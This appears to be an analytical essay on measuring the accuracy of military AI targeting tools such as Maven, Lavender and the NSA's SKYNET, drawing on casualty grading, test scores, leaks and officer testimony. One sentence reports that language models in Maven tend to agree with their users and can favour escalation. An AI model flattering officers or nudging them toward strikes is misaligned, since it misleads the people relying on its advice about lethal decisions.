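On 2 August 2018 an American air strike destroyed a vehicle near the village of Gobanle in Somalia and killed four men. US Africa Command, which runs American operations there, called all four terrorists. Amnesty International concluded that three were civilians: Abdisamad Sheikh Issack Mohamed, 35, who worked for the telecoms company Hormuud, and two well-diggers, Adan Hassan Yarow and Abdi Nurow Adan, both 58. Airwars grades the incident "fair". The table shows what each of the other grades would have required.

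| Grade | What Airwars requires | When Gobanle would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A military accepts responsibility for harming civilians | If Africa Command accepted that any of the three was a civilian |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed military action nearby on that date | Its present grade |
| Weak | A single source, often with names or images | If only the first news report existed |
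| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible | If some sources blamed another country's aircraft |
| Discounted | Evidence that the dead were combatants, that somebody else was responsible, or that no civilian came to harm | If evidence showed that all three men were fighters |

An incident with overwhelming evidence stays at "fair" until the military admits it, so the grades do not rank incidents by probability. The US-led coalition twice rejected allegations about a strike at Baghouz in Syria on 18 March 2019 as "non-credible". It reopened the case after press coverage, and the Pentagon then officially confirmed the incident, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. The confirmation did not settle how many civilians died. Local sources alleged at least 160 civilian deaths, while a mostly classified American investigation concluded that nearly all of the dead were combatants.

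"Fair" also means something slightly different in Gaza. Local sources there rarely name Israel because they take its responsibility for granted, so Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) requires only one source that names the party responsible. Airwars also assumes a victim was a civilian unless a source specifies otherwise. Where sources dispute a victim's status, it sets the minimum number of civilian deaths at zero. The numbers of "fair" incidents in Gaza and Somalia therefore reflect different thresholds.

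### Why the military and the recorder disagreed

Africa Command judged the Gobanle allegation "not credible". Both sides accept that an American strike killed the men and disagree only about who three of them were.

The command's assessment, dated 28 August 2018, traced the allegation to Somaliamemo, a news site that the command considers sympathetic to al-Shabaab. Amnesty later interviewed seven people, including witnesses, people who saw the bodies and people who knew the victims. A senior local official also told Amnesty that three civilians had died. The Intercept reported that when Amnesty presented its findings, the command again cited the website's unreliability and did not address the new evidence. Under the 2023 instruction, the military must reopen a case if it receives relevant new information that could change the result, but the command handled the Gobanle case before that rule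 existed.

The command gave four reasons for thinking the men belonged to al-Shabaab. They were in a known stronghold of the group, they were travelling with a known leader, two of the four men appeared to be armed, and nobody had seen them digging a well. Travelling with a leader is evidence of membership, though someone outside the group might also share a lift with him. Being in a stronghold doesn't distinguish members from other residents. If the leader was one of the two who appeared to be armed, two of the other three were not seen with weapons. The lack of any sighting of them digging is weak evidence, because surveillance before a strike covers only part of a man's working life. A witness told Amnesty that the men had a shovel and a hammer with them.

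Amnesty's evidence also has limits, because neighbours may not know that a man works for an armed group, and people living under al-Shabaab may be afraid to say so. The command may also have had intelligence it did not describe. On the published evidence, though, the case that at least one of the three was a civilian looks stronger than the case that none was.

Each side's starting presumption mattered as much as its evidence, and when evidence is as thin as it was for Gobanle, the presumption can decide the result. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations in Africa until 2017, said that American forces treated all military-aged men seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in places sympathetic to the group as legitimate targets. Africa Command disputed this. Airwars starts from the opposite presumption, as does the law of war, which requires an attacker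 to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

Militaries and outsiders also have access to different information. After the strike near El Buur in April 2018, an American investigating officer quickly found that his unit had killed a woman and a child but doubted that anyone would ever learn who they were. The Pulitzer Center (2023) names them as Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her daughter Mariam, 4, and its report includes their relatives. For a year, U.S. Africa Command's headquarters did not learn of the officer's finding, and the command's public denial stood. The command blamed a reporting error.

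The military's access to information that outsiders lack is sometimes a good reason to believe its account. It rejected an allegation that a strike near Basra, in Somalia, had killed 12 members of one family, because the place and time matched no American operation in its records. If those records were complete, the mismatch is strong evidence that somebody else was responsible. The military also rejected a claim that a strike on a rickshaw had killed civilians, citing "classified evidence captured at the scene", which may be decisive but which outsiders cannot assess.

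### What an accuracy claim should have to meet

Checkers apply a standard of proof when they decide each case, and readers apply one again when they decide whether to believe the overall accuracy figure. Suppose every man on a target list is 60 per cent likely to be a fighter. Checkers who ask whether each man is "more likely than not" a fighter will mark every name as correct and report 100 per cent precision, although about 40 per cent of the names are probably wrong. Checkers who require proof beyond reasonable doubt will report zero precision. Nobody has said which standard the Israeli staff used when they found Lavender to be 90 per cent accurate, so the figure is hard to interpret even if they made no mistakes.

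The Pentagon has already written a reasonable test for casualty totals. Its *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) defines credible information as what a reasonable person would believe "sufficiently accurate for the purpose for which the information will be used". Officials must consider the source's record, how the source obtained the information, and whether anything supports or contradicts it. If they have no credible casualty figure, they must decline to give one.

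The memo covers only casualty figures, but the same test would suit accuracy claims. Cameron Stanley's statement to Congress that AI is "often more accurate" than analysts would fail it, because he did not explain how anyone had measured this. Tying the standard to the purpose also makes sense, because evidence that is good enough for a press release may be far too weak for a decision to bomb people based on a score.

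The memo also bars officials from citing as authoritative any casualty figures that come from designated terrorist groups, from governments those groups control, or from anyone who relies on them. Such groups do have reasons to inflate figures, but this blanket ban is harder to defend because it disregards a source's record, which officials should consider under the memo's own definition.

### Who should carry the burden

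Ordinarily, whoever makes a claim has to prove it. If a military says its system is accurate but produces no evidence, its claim is unproven, though not necessarily false. A critic who says the system makes more mistakes than human analysts has to prove that too. But the military holds nearly all the evidence either of them would need.

Some courts make allowances when one side controls the evidence. When someone dies in custody, the European Court of Human Rights expects the state to explain the death, because only the authorities know what happened. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. Because Albania controlled the area, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The same reasoning would let outsiders presume that a military AI system performs badly when its owner refuses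 to release results. If a military faces no penalty for withholding results, it does best to publish the good ones and classify the rest.

However, secrecy can be lawful, and a refusal to disclose may prove little. In the same judgment, the court declined to draw any conclusion from Britain's withholding of naval orders on grounds of secrecy. If silence were presumed to count against a military, an armed group could also invent allegations that the military could refute only by exposing an informant.

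A military's silence about an AI system's accuracy is stronger evidence that the system is bad if the military would usually publish good results. Suppose that the system is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the military would publish bad results 5 per cent of the time. If it would publish good results 90 per cent of the time, silence lowers the chance that the system is good from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. If secrecy rules let it publish good results only 30 per cent of the time, silence lowers that chance to about 42 per cent.

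A military's silence proves little about details that would help an enemy, such as how often a system errs in different terrain, and more about the results of past strikes. When Africa Command cited operational security, Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty told The Intercept that the reasons for choosing a target could hardly still be so sensitive months or years after the battle. But a military may also be silent because it never checked. Central Command has one investigation for 13,629 munitions, so it may have no error rate to hide for its strikes on Iran. If so, disclosure would not help, and any claim about the accuracy of those strikes would lack support.

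## Tests by militaries, governments and vendors

Few test results for military targeting software have become public, and the best-known ones date from 2024. Soldiers looking at several kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. The Maven software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, took these figures from Bloomberg. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, trace the 60 and 84 per cent figures to evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and call them the most recent public test data. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the Corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024, so the scores may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the software that US forces used in Iran.

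### What the Maven scores measured

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, told The Wire China that the programme's staff struggled to measure its accuracy, partly because they had no human baseline to compare it with. The staff also argued that comparing software with people was unfair, because software can search far more territory and leave people to check what it finds.

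If the military uses Maven that way, false alarms matter as much as missed tanks, but the 60 per cent figure appears to measure only the share of tanks found. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. At those rates, in an area of 1,000 square kilometres containing 500 tanks, Maven would find 300 tanks and make 10,000 false detections, so about 3 per cent of its detections would be right. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each detection would need more than 28 hours to check them all. This is not an estimate of Maven's real precision, because the two figures probably come from different tests and the false detections may include things other than tanks.

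Confusion between measures might also explain why two accounts of Maven's early days conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them. Both accounts could be true because most ground is empty, and false detections there can outnumber correct detections elsewhere. If one patch in ten held a vehicle, and the software correctly classified 80 per cent of the patches with vehicles and 80 per cent of those without, 69 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

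The operators in Somalia also complained that the software's labels distracted them by flickering on and off, because it assessed each frame of video separately, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Neither figure covers this problem.

The comparison most favourable to Maven comes from a single incident. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when a man walked into view, and an analyst took about 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Manson also described the incident in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). The incident is good evidence that such software can save a bystander, and the comparison is fair for that one case because the analyst and the software had the same video. But people retell this case because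 the software did well in it. To learn how often the software would help, the military would have to run it on video from a random sample of past strikes.

### Newer versions and language models

Since 2024, officials have mostly published figures about speed. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's computer vision in 2023, said the best measure of a year was how quickly the agency ran imagery through its models. That delay had improved by 80 per cent, he said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives that Maven has helped with. This wording leaves open whether the models have reached that level.

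NGA also accredits models against criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven programme. Written criteria are better than none, but in that case the agency was assessing its own model.

The figures for language models also measure speed. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models arrived and 5,000 afterwards. The number of Maven users has grown from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000, according to Harper (2026).

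A language model also needs a different kind of test from an object detector. In Maven it looks for patterns across thousands of detections and helps analysts work out what an enemy intends and how to respond. Such advice has no single correct label, but evaluators could still check whether each statement in a summary matches the underlying records, whether the summary omits evidence against striking, and whether the advice changes when an officer hints at the answer he wants. Manson told NPR that chatbots tend to agree with their users and can favour escalation. Someone assured her that instructions added to the prompt control this rather well, but she thinks it needs continual testing.

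### From desert to jungle and snow

A model that scores well on one kind of image can score badly on another. Maven's models had success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan, but the rate fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. An average can hide such a drop. If 90 per cent of the test images came from the desert and 10 per cent from the jungle, the same models would score 66 per cent overall, which would badly mislead a unit heading to the jungle.

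Detection scores also fell in Ukraine in 2022, to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models performed poorly in snow and could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for battle damage assessment. An NGA official told C4ISRNET that the agency had not typically trained its models on destroyed equipment (*Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*, 2023).

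The scores later began to recover. Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the vendors retrained their algorithms, sometimes overnight. A military that wants AI mainly for the opening days of a war may not have time to gather new images and retrain.

Choosing models by their test scores can also make those scores overstate their accuracy. In 2021 and 2022, the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If all 1,500 could recognise 60 per cent of objects and each were tested on 100 images, the highest score would be about 75 per cent by chance. If the military chose its algorithms by score, it would have needed to test them again on new images to measure the accuracy of those it chose.

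Demonstrations are even weaker evidence. Officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson says accuracy at sea is "not where anyone would want it to be", and that even a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

### How a sound operational test works

An operational test checks whether the people who will use a system can do their job with it in realistic conditions. It needs images from the place where the military expects to fight, and the developers must not have trained on them. Evaluators should hold back whole flights, and preferably whole regions and seasons, rather than just a random tenth of the images. Neighbouring frames of a drone video are almost identical, so a model can do well on one after training on the next.

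The labels also have to be as specific as the decision requires. Pierson, a former director of analysis at NGA, notes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while targeting can depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

The operators should be ordinary members of the units that will use the system, with the training and time they would have in war. Another team has to play the enemy, and it should be free to hide vehicles, build decoys and change its methods once it learns what the software detects. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as opponents modify their equipment and practise deception.

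A fair comparison gives the same material to three groups: analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software. A military would deploy the third, which could do worse than analysts alone if people stop looking outside the boxes the software draws. Evaluators need more cases to detect smaller differences. To have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, they would need about 50 tanks per group if the true rates were 84 and 60 per cent, but about 1,000 per group if the rates were five points apart.

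Evaluators should also decide how much weight to give each kind of error before they see the results, because anyone who sets the weights afterwards can choose them to favor one version of a system. Suppose a test includes 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Version A finds 60 tanks and wrongly flags 10 civilian vehicles, while version B finds 84 tanks and wrongly flags 20. If both kinds of error count equally, B is better, with 36 errors against 50. But if wrongly flagging a civilian vehicle counts ten times as much as missing a tank, A is better, with a penalty of 140 against 216.

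### Face recognition in Gaza

Face recognition software, unlike targeting software, has a public test run by an independent body. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs algorithms from many companies on photographs the companies have not seen and publishes the results by company name, so outsiders can compare vendors on the same images. The scores depend heavily on the type of photograph. Leading algorithms rarely fail on mugshots and visa photographs, in which people face the camera in good light, but they do worse on profile views and poor webcam images. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote a high score on mugshots to a customer who will mostly use the software on harder images.

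In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Israeli forces in Gaza were using software from Corsight, an Israeli company that advertised accurate recognition with less than half of a face visible. Israeli soldiers found that the software performed poorly on grainy footage and obscured faces, and it wrongly flagged some civilians as wanted militants. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) also says that face-recognition errors contributed to the wrongful arrest and interrogation of Palestinians.

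A tiny error rate can produce many false alarms, because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people, 100 of them wanted, walk through a checkpoint with a watchlist of 5,000 faces, so the software makes 50 million comparisons. With one false match per million, it would raise 50 false alarms, and if it also recognised 90 of the wanted people, 64 per cent of its alarms would be right. If poor images raised the rate to one false match per 100,000, there would be 500 false alarms, and only 15 per cent of all alarms would be right, even if the software still recognised those 90 people. A company's score on good photographs is therefore little use at a checkpoint. The outcome also depends on what soldiers do after an alarm, which NIST does not test.

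### Who tests for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic trials of major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the cuts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began to develop clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

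On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the department to deploy new models within about a month. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to do this work and directs no money to it. The memorandum does order standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts. Congress had separately authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the department missed the deadlines for all three.

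Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the military cannot verify whether an AI product does what its vendor promises. The Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks, and its contracts often deny it the right to train AI on data from its own operations. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get enough data from proprietary systems to monitor their performance.

The evidence for a shortage of independent testers is strong. Kane and Chaudhry's further claim, that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct, is harder to establish. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so results could exist in secret. The 18th Airborne Corps also made a useful comparison between Maven and human analysts on its own. But the unit has built its work around Maven, so it has a stake in the result that an independent test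 office wouldn't have.

### The case for speed

The department has serious reasons to hurry. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Officials also fear that China will act on such data first. Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". Pierson argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions are now the obstacle. That argument is more convincing for finding vehicles than for choosing targets, because Pierson also says targeting needs constantly updated labels and much stricter validation.

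Delay can make a system less accurate. Pierson complains that approval processes prevent models from being updated, and in the first weeks of the Ukraine war a model retrained the night before was probably safer than one approved a year earlier. Some of Maven's supporters say that delay has also led to civilian deaths. After an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance to the project. He wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. He may be right, and the Pentagon could test his claim by running its software on the recordings, if they survive.

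A security authorisation establishes whether software is safe to connect to a military network, and it can take 12 to 18 months. As a sensible compromise, Kane and Chaudhry would replace it with provisional approval and continuous monitoring, but would not relax the separate test of whether the software works. The military could do part of that test within hours by scoring each new version on a stored set of secret, labelled images. Exercises with operators take much longer, so the military could reserve them for major changes.

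### Testing people, data and tempo together

In August 2026, Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* proposed that states evaluate the whole targeting system before using it: the model, its data and screens, the operators, the command structure, and the speed at which outputs become decisions. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove in advance that the system can work within the law, using information supplied by AI companies. They argue that the companies' current tests mostly compare models in static conditions and reveal little about how people behave under pressure.

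The number of mistakes that get past analysts can vary widely even when the software's accuracy stays the same, because it also depends on how many targets the software nominates and how long analysts have to check each one. Suppose software that is 80 per cent accurate nominates 1,000 targets, so 200 are wrong. Analysts with five minutes for each target might catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, which leaves 20. With 20 seconds they might catch 30 per cent, which leaves 140. If the software then nominates 5,000 targets at the same accuracy and analysts still have 20 seconds for each, 700 mistakes get through. In September, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

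Older technology has failed in this way. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had been tested for decades, but Kane and Chaudhry write that its largely automatic mode had conditioned crews to trust it, and a Pentagon task force later found that the crews had no way to question what their sensors showed. In Afghanistan in 2001, a targeting device ran out of battery while US forces were calling in a strike. When it came back on, it reset the coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. A test of the device's accuracy alone could easily have missed this reset.

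Kane and Chaudhry suggest experiments that measure how closely operators check the software's output at wartime speed. Evaluators could plant known mistakes among real nominations, vary the time allowed, and count how many the operators catch. The results would also help a commander choose a safe pace. Operators who know they are in a test will probably be more careful than they would be weeks into a war, so the results would tend to make the system look better than it is.

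Shoker and Dorsey do not say what result would be good enough. A practical minimum would be to do no worse than a team working without AI, tested on the same cases with the same penalties for error. Pierson thinks AI often has to meet a higher standard than human analysts, and the soldiers who beat Maven in 2024 still got about one tank in six wrong.

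## Leaked documents and insider testimony

The 90 per cent figure for Lavender is public only because Israeli intelligence officers described a secret check to a journalist. Outsiders have also learned about such systems from classified American documents and from data that the Israeli military apparently put online by mistake. A technical document can show how developers tested a system, which officers may never have known, but it may leave out how people used the system, which officers can describe.

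### What six officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six officers in +972 Magazine. All six had served in the Gaza war and had worked directly with AI that generated targets. He did not name them, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify what they said. The number of people behind each claim varies widely:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
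| Lavender played a central role in the early bombing | Six |
| At its peak it listed about 37,000 people | Four |
| The army attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs | Three |
| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two, one for each number |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One |
| An officer added some 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative | One |
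| Staff checked a sample and found 90 per cent accuracy | Not stated |

The 90 per cent check is the claim that matters most for accuracy, and the one for which Abraham does not say how many sources he had. Readers cannot tell whether one officer described the check or all six, or whether any of them took part in it. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds that Unit 8200, which had developed Lavender, carried out the check. The figure is therefore a self-report, a result that the maker or user of a system gives out from its own tests.

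Abraham shared the same six accounts with the Guardian before publication, so the newspaper's article is not independent confirmation. Reading both articles can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In +972 Magazine, B. says both that "the machine did it coldly" and that he spent 20 seconds on each target. The Guardian attributes the second remark to "another Lavender user". One of these attributions must be wrong, and if the Guardian's is, its article presents one witness as two. The newspaper did have other sources on earlier wars, who said that officers used to discuss each human target before a legal adviser signed it off.

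The officers disagreed about whether the limit was 15 or 20 civilians, and also about how long the bombing of junior militants lasted. E. said it lasted only for the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another source said the list of people being tracked grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The army reportedly began to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, the mass bombing was ending just as the 90 per cent result came in, and the figure would describe few actual strikes.

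Honest witnesses could disagree in this way if they worked in different rooms while the rules kept changing. The disagreement is also mild evidence that they didn't coordinate their accounts, because if they had, they would probably have agreed on how long the bombing lasted.

### What the lecture and the book confirm

Two sources that predate the controversy over Lavender support part of the testimony. One is a February 2023 lecture by Col. Yoav of Unit 8200. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said his unit started from known subgroups, calculated each one's close circle of contacts and other relevant features, and ranked the results. He said new digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day operation of 2021, and that such work had sometimes taken almost a year in the past. Abraham obtained the lecture slides, which illustrate a machine that learns the features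 of known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them.

The other source is a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, published under a pen name. Five people from the unit confirmed to +972 Magazine that he wrote it. He argued that a target machine could produce "tens of thousands of targets", while people would still decide whether to attack.

The lecture and the book make it very likely that Unit 8200 had software that scored people by their resemblance to known militants. Neither mentions Lavender by name or supports the claims of 37,000 names, a 90 per cent check or 20-second reviews. The figure of 37,000 is also 185 times the 200 targets in the lecture, so a careful procedure in 2021 would be weak evidence of practice in 2023. Yoav and Sariel both stressed human decisions, the central point of the military's reply to the officers.

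### What the Israeli military denied

The IDF told Abraham that its systems were "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. The two sides agree that Lavender existed and that analysts used it, but they disagree about what it did.

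The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with Yoav's lecture, in which, according to Human Rights Watch, he described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The military may have stopped using that tool, or it may count only a final verdict as a prediction. In the current version of its web page on the subject, updated in October 2026, the IDF makes a narrower denial, rejecting the claim that Lavender and Habsora "autonomously select" targets and saying that analysts may not rely on either tool alone. But the officers had described people approving each name after a few seconds, not a fully autonomous system.

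Much of the military's reply is about what its directives require, while the officers described what people did, so both accounts could be true if staff ignored the directives. Neither the statement nor the web page mentions the sample check or the practice of checking only whether a target was male. Opinio Juris adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

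The officers said the army set a fixed limit on civilian deaths in any strike on a junior militant, while the military says it assesses each strike individually and never by category. The approval files for a few dozen strikes could settle this contradiction without revealing how Lavender works.

### The SKYNET slides

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, tried a similar method in Pakistan. The Intercept (2015) published the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a slide deck from June 2012 that Edward Snowden had leaked. NSA analysts scored about 55 million phone users on 80 features of their travel and phone use, looking for people who behaved like couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders.

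The analysts had only seven known examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card identity. They hid one, trained a classifier to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They repeated this for all seven, using 100,000 random phone users they assumed were innocent. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random users. The analysts then added training examples from NSA reports that contained the word "courier", and this false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

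Of the 55 million phone users whom the NSA scored, 0.18 per cent is 99,000 people and 0.008 per cent is 4,400. *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) puts the lower figure at 15,000 because it applies the rate to Pakistan's whole population. Even 4,400 false positives would far outnumber the few real couriers. If there were 200 couriers and the classifier found half, only about 2 per cent of the people it flagged would be couriers.

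The error rates are also much less certain than they look. With seven examples, the threshold that misses half of them depends on how highly the third or fourth courier happened to score. If the classifier found four of the seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. The false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent is also based on few cases, since it amounts to eight people out of 100,000.

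Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the assessment was "completely bullshit" if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training. This objection doesn't apply to the couriers, because the NSA did hold each courier out of the training data when testing on that courier. It could still apply to the innocent users, because it is unclear from the slides whether the analysts trained and tested on different ones. If they used the same ones, the real false-positive rates would be higher.

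Ball's other, stronger objection is that seven couriers from one known cluster are too few to represent all couriers, so the model would overlook anyone who worked differently. He was milder in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, where he called the algorithm itself good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative.

The slides contain some evidence that the scores were useful. Of the 500 highest-scoring users, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, while chance alone would have produced fewer than one. But surveillance targets are not necessarily couriers, and The Intercept found members of Pakistan's intelligence service among the top results.

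The highest scorer among people who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He already had a number on a terrorism watch list, so the label may have come from an older file instead of the score. Whether his ranking was a mistake depends on what the NSA wanted the software to find. It was built to detect people who move like couriers, and a reporter who travels to meet militants does, but his score was very weak evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

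The slides do not show that the scores led to any strike. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much work remained. Despite their headline, Grothoff and Porup concede that they do not know what happened to the people the software flagged. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it more likely that such analysis was one of several sources of intelligence than the sole basis for choosing targets. The NSA also had a reason to follow couriers instead of killing them, since the CIA had found bin Laden by tracking one. George Danezis of University College London suggested that the NSA might have applied the classifier only to people already close to known suspects. If so, far fewer innocent people would have been at risk than the 99,000 figure implies.

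### The data in the evacuation website

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website for Gaza. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed, for each one, population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops, the cumulative number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families.

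Human Rights Watch mapped the troop data and found that it matched the known state of the war in mid-November 2023, when Israeli forces controlled most of northern Gaza but had not yet entered Khan Yunis in the south. The file's 620 blocks also matched a map that officers had shown journalists in October 2023, which divided Gaza into 620 sections and tracked the evacuation through phone signals. A forger could have copied these details from news reports, but would also have had to get the file onto a military website.

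Mondoweiss (2024), a pro-Palestinian news site, reported that an activist collective had also found secret data in the source code of the military's evacuation map, which the map's website sent to every visitor's browser. If both groups found the same file, that is stronger evidence that the data was there, but not of what it meant. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* states that the organisation sent the military detailed questions on 13 May and received no reply.

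The exposed data shows a possible cause of error, though it gives no error rate. The population figures were consistent with a census about ten years old, and Gaza's population had grown by more than a quarter in a decade. Software that started from those figures would tend to underestimate the number of bystanders unless it corrected for growth. The blocks also averaged about 3,700 residents, so a block's count could not show whether a family was still in a particular house.

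### How to weigh a leak

The same tests apply to these three leaks, to the leaked Israeli database of dead fighters, and to leaks about the school strike in Minab.

A source is most reliable on what he did or saw himself. B. knew how long he spent on each target. His claim that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands is less reliable, because the army reportedly did not assess the results of strikes on junior militants. He may have based it on what colleagues told him or on the occasional case that came to light, but neither would be enough to reliably estimate the share of mistakes with that cause.

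Publishers' motives matter as well as sources' motives. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before. A publication with that view has a reason to choose the most damaging quotations, though this does not make them false. Admissions against a source's own interest deserve more trust. The officer who said he had added 1,200 people to the tracking system had nothing obvious to gain by inventing the claim, and in retrospect he called adding them "a serious decision".

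Several sources are much stronger evidence than one only if they learned what they claim independently. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each officer is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Four independent officers would raise its probability to 99.6 per cent. If all four were repeating one briefing, it would rise only to 80 per cent. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but Abraham does not report how they learned it.

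Physical evidence can support one part of an account while leaving the rest open. According to UN figures, more than half of the people killed in the first month belonged to just 1,340 families. This fits the officers' claim that the army bombed militants at home, but the figures would look much the same if analysts had picked those homes without any software. Satellite images and videos confirm that a strike on al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023 destroyed several large apartment buildings, but they cannot confirm one source's claim that commanders had authorised about 300 civilian deaths there.

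A denial is strongest when it is specific enough for somebody to disprove. If the Israeli military said that no sample check took place, a single document could disprove it, so the statement would be some evidence that there was no check. The NSA's refusal to answer detailed questions about SKYNET proves little, because the agency would probably have refused whether or not the program had led to strikes.

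Readers also need to ask what a leak leaves out. The SKYNET slides give error rates but do not explain what analysts did with a high score. The Lavender accounts describe how the system's output was used, but The Guardian points out that they do not specify the algorithm's training data or explain how it reached its conclusions.

### The people who don't talk

People who are troubled by a system have more reason to speak to a journalist than people who are satisfied with it. Suppose 300 officers use a system and 30 of them are troubled by it. If one in 10 of the troubled officers and one in 90 of the others talk to a journalist, the journalist will hear from three people in each group. Half of the sources will be critics, although critics make up only a tenth of the users.

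Some of the Lavender sources defended the system. B. said it had "proven itself". Another officer argued that in war there was no time to build a full case against every junior militant, so it was worth accepting the software's errors and the civilian deaths that followed. These defenders also described how little checking took place, and because they thought the lack of checking was justified, they had less reason to exaggerate it. The selection of sources is therefore a bigger problem for any estimate of how many officers approved of Lavender than for the basic account of how they used it.

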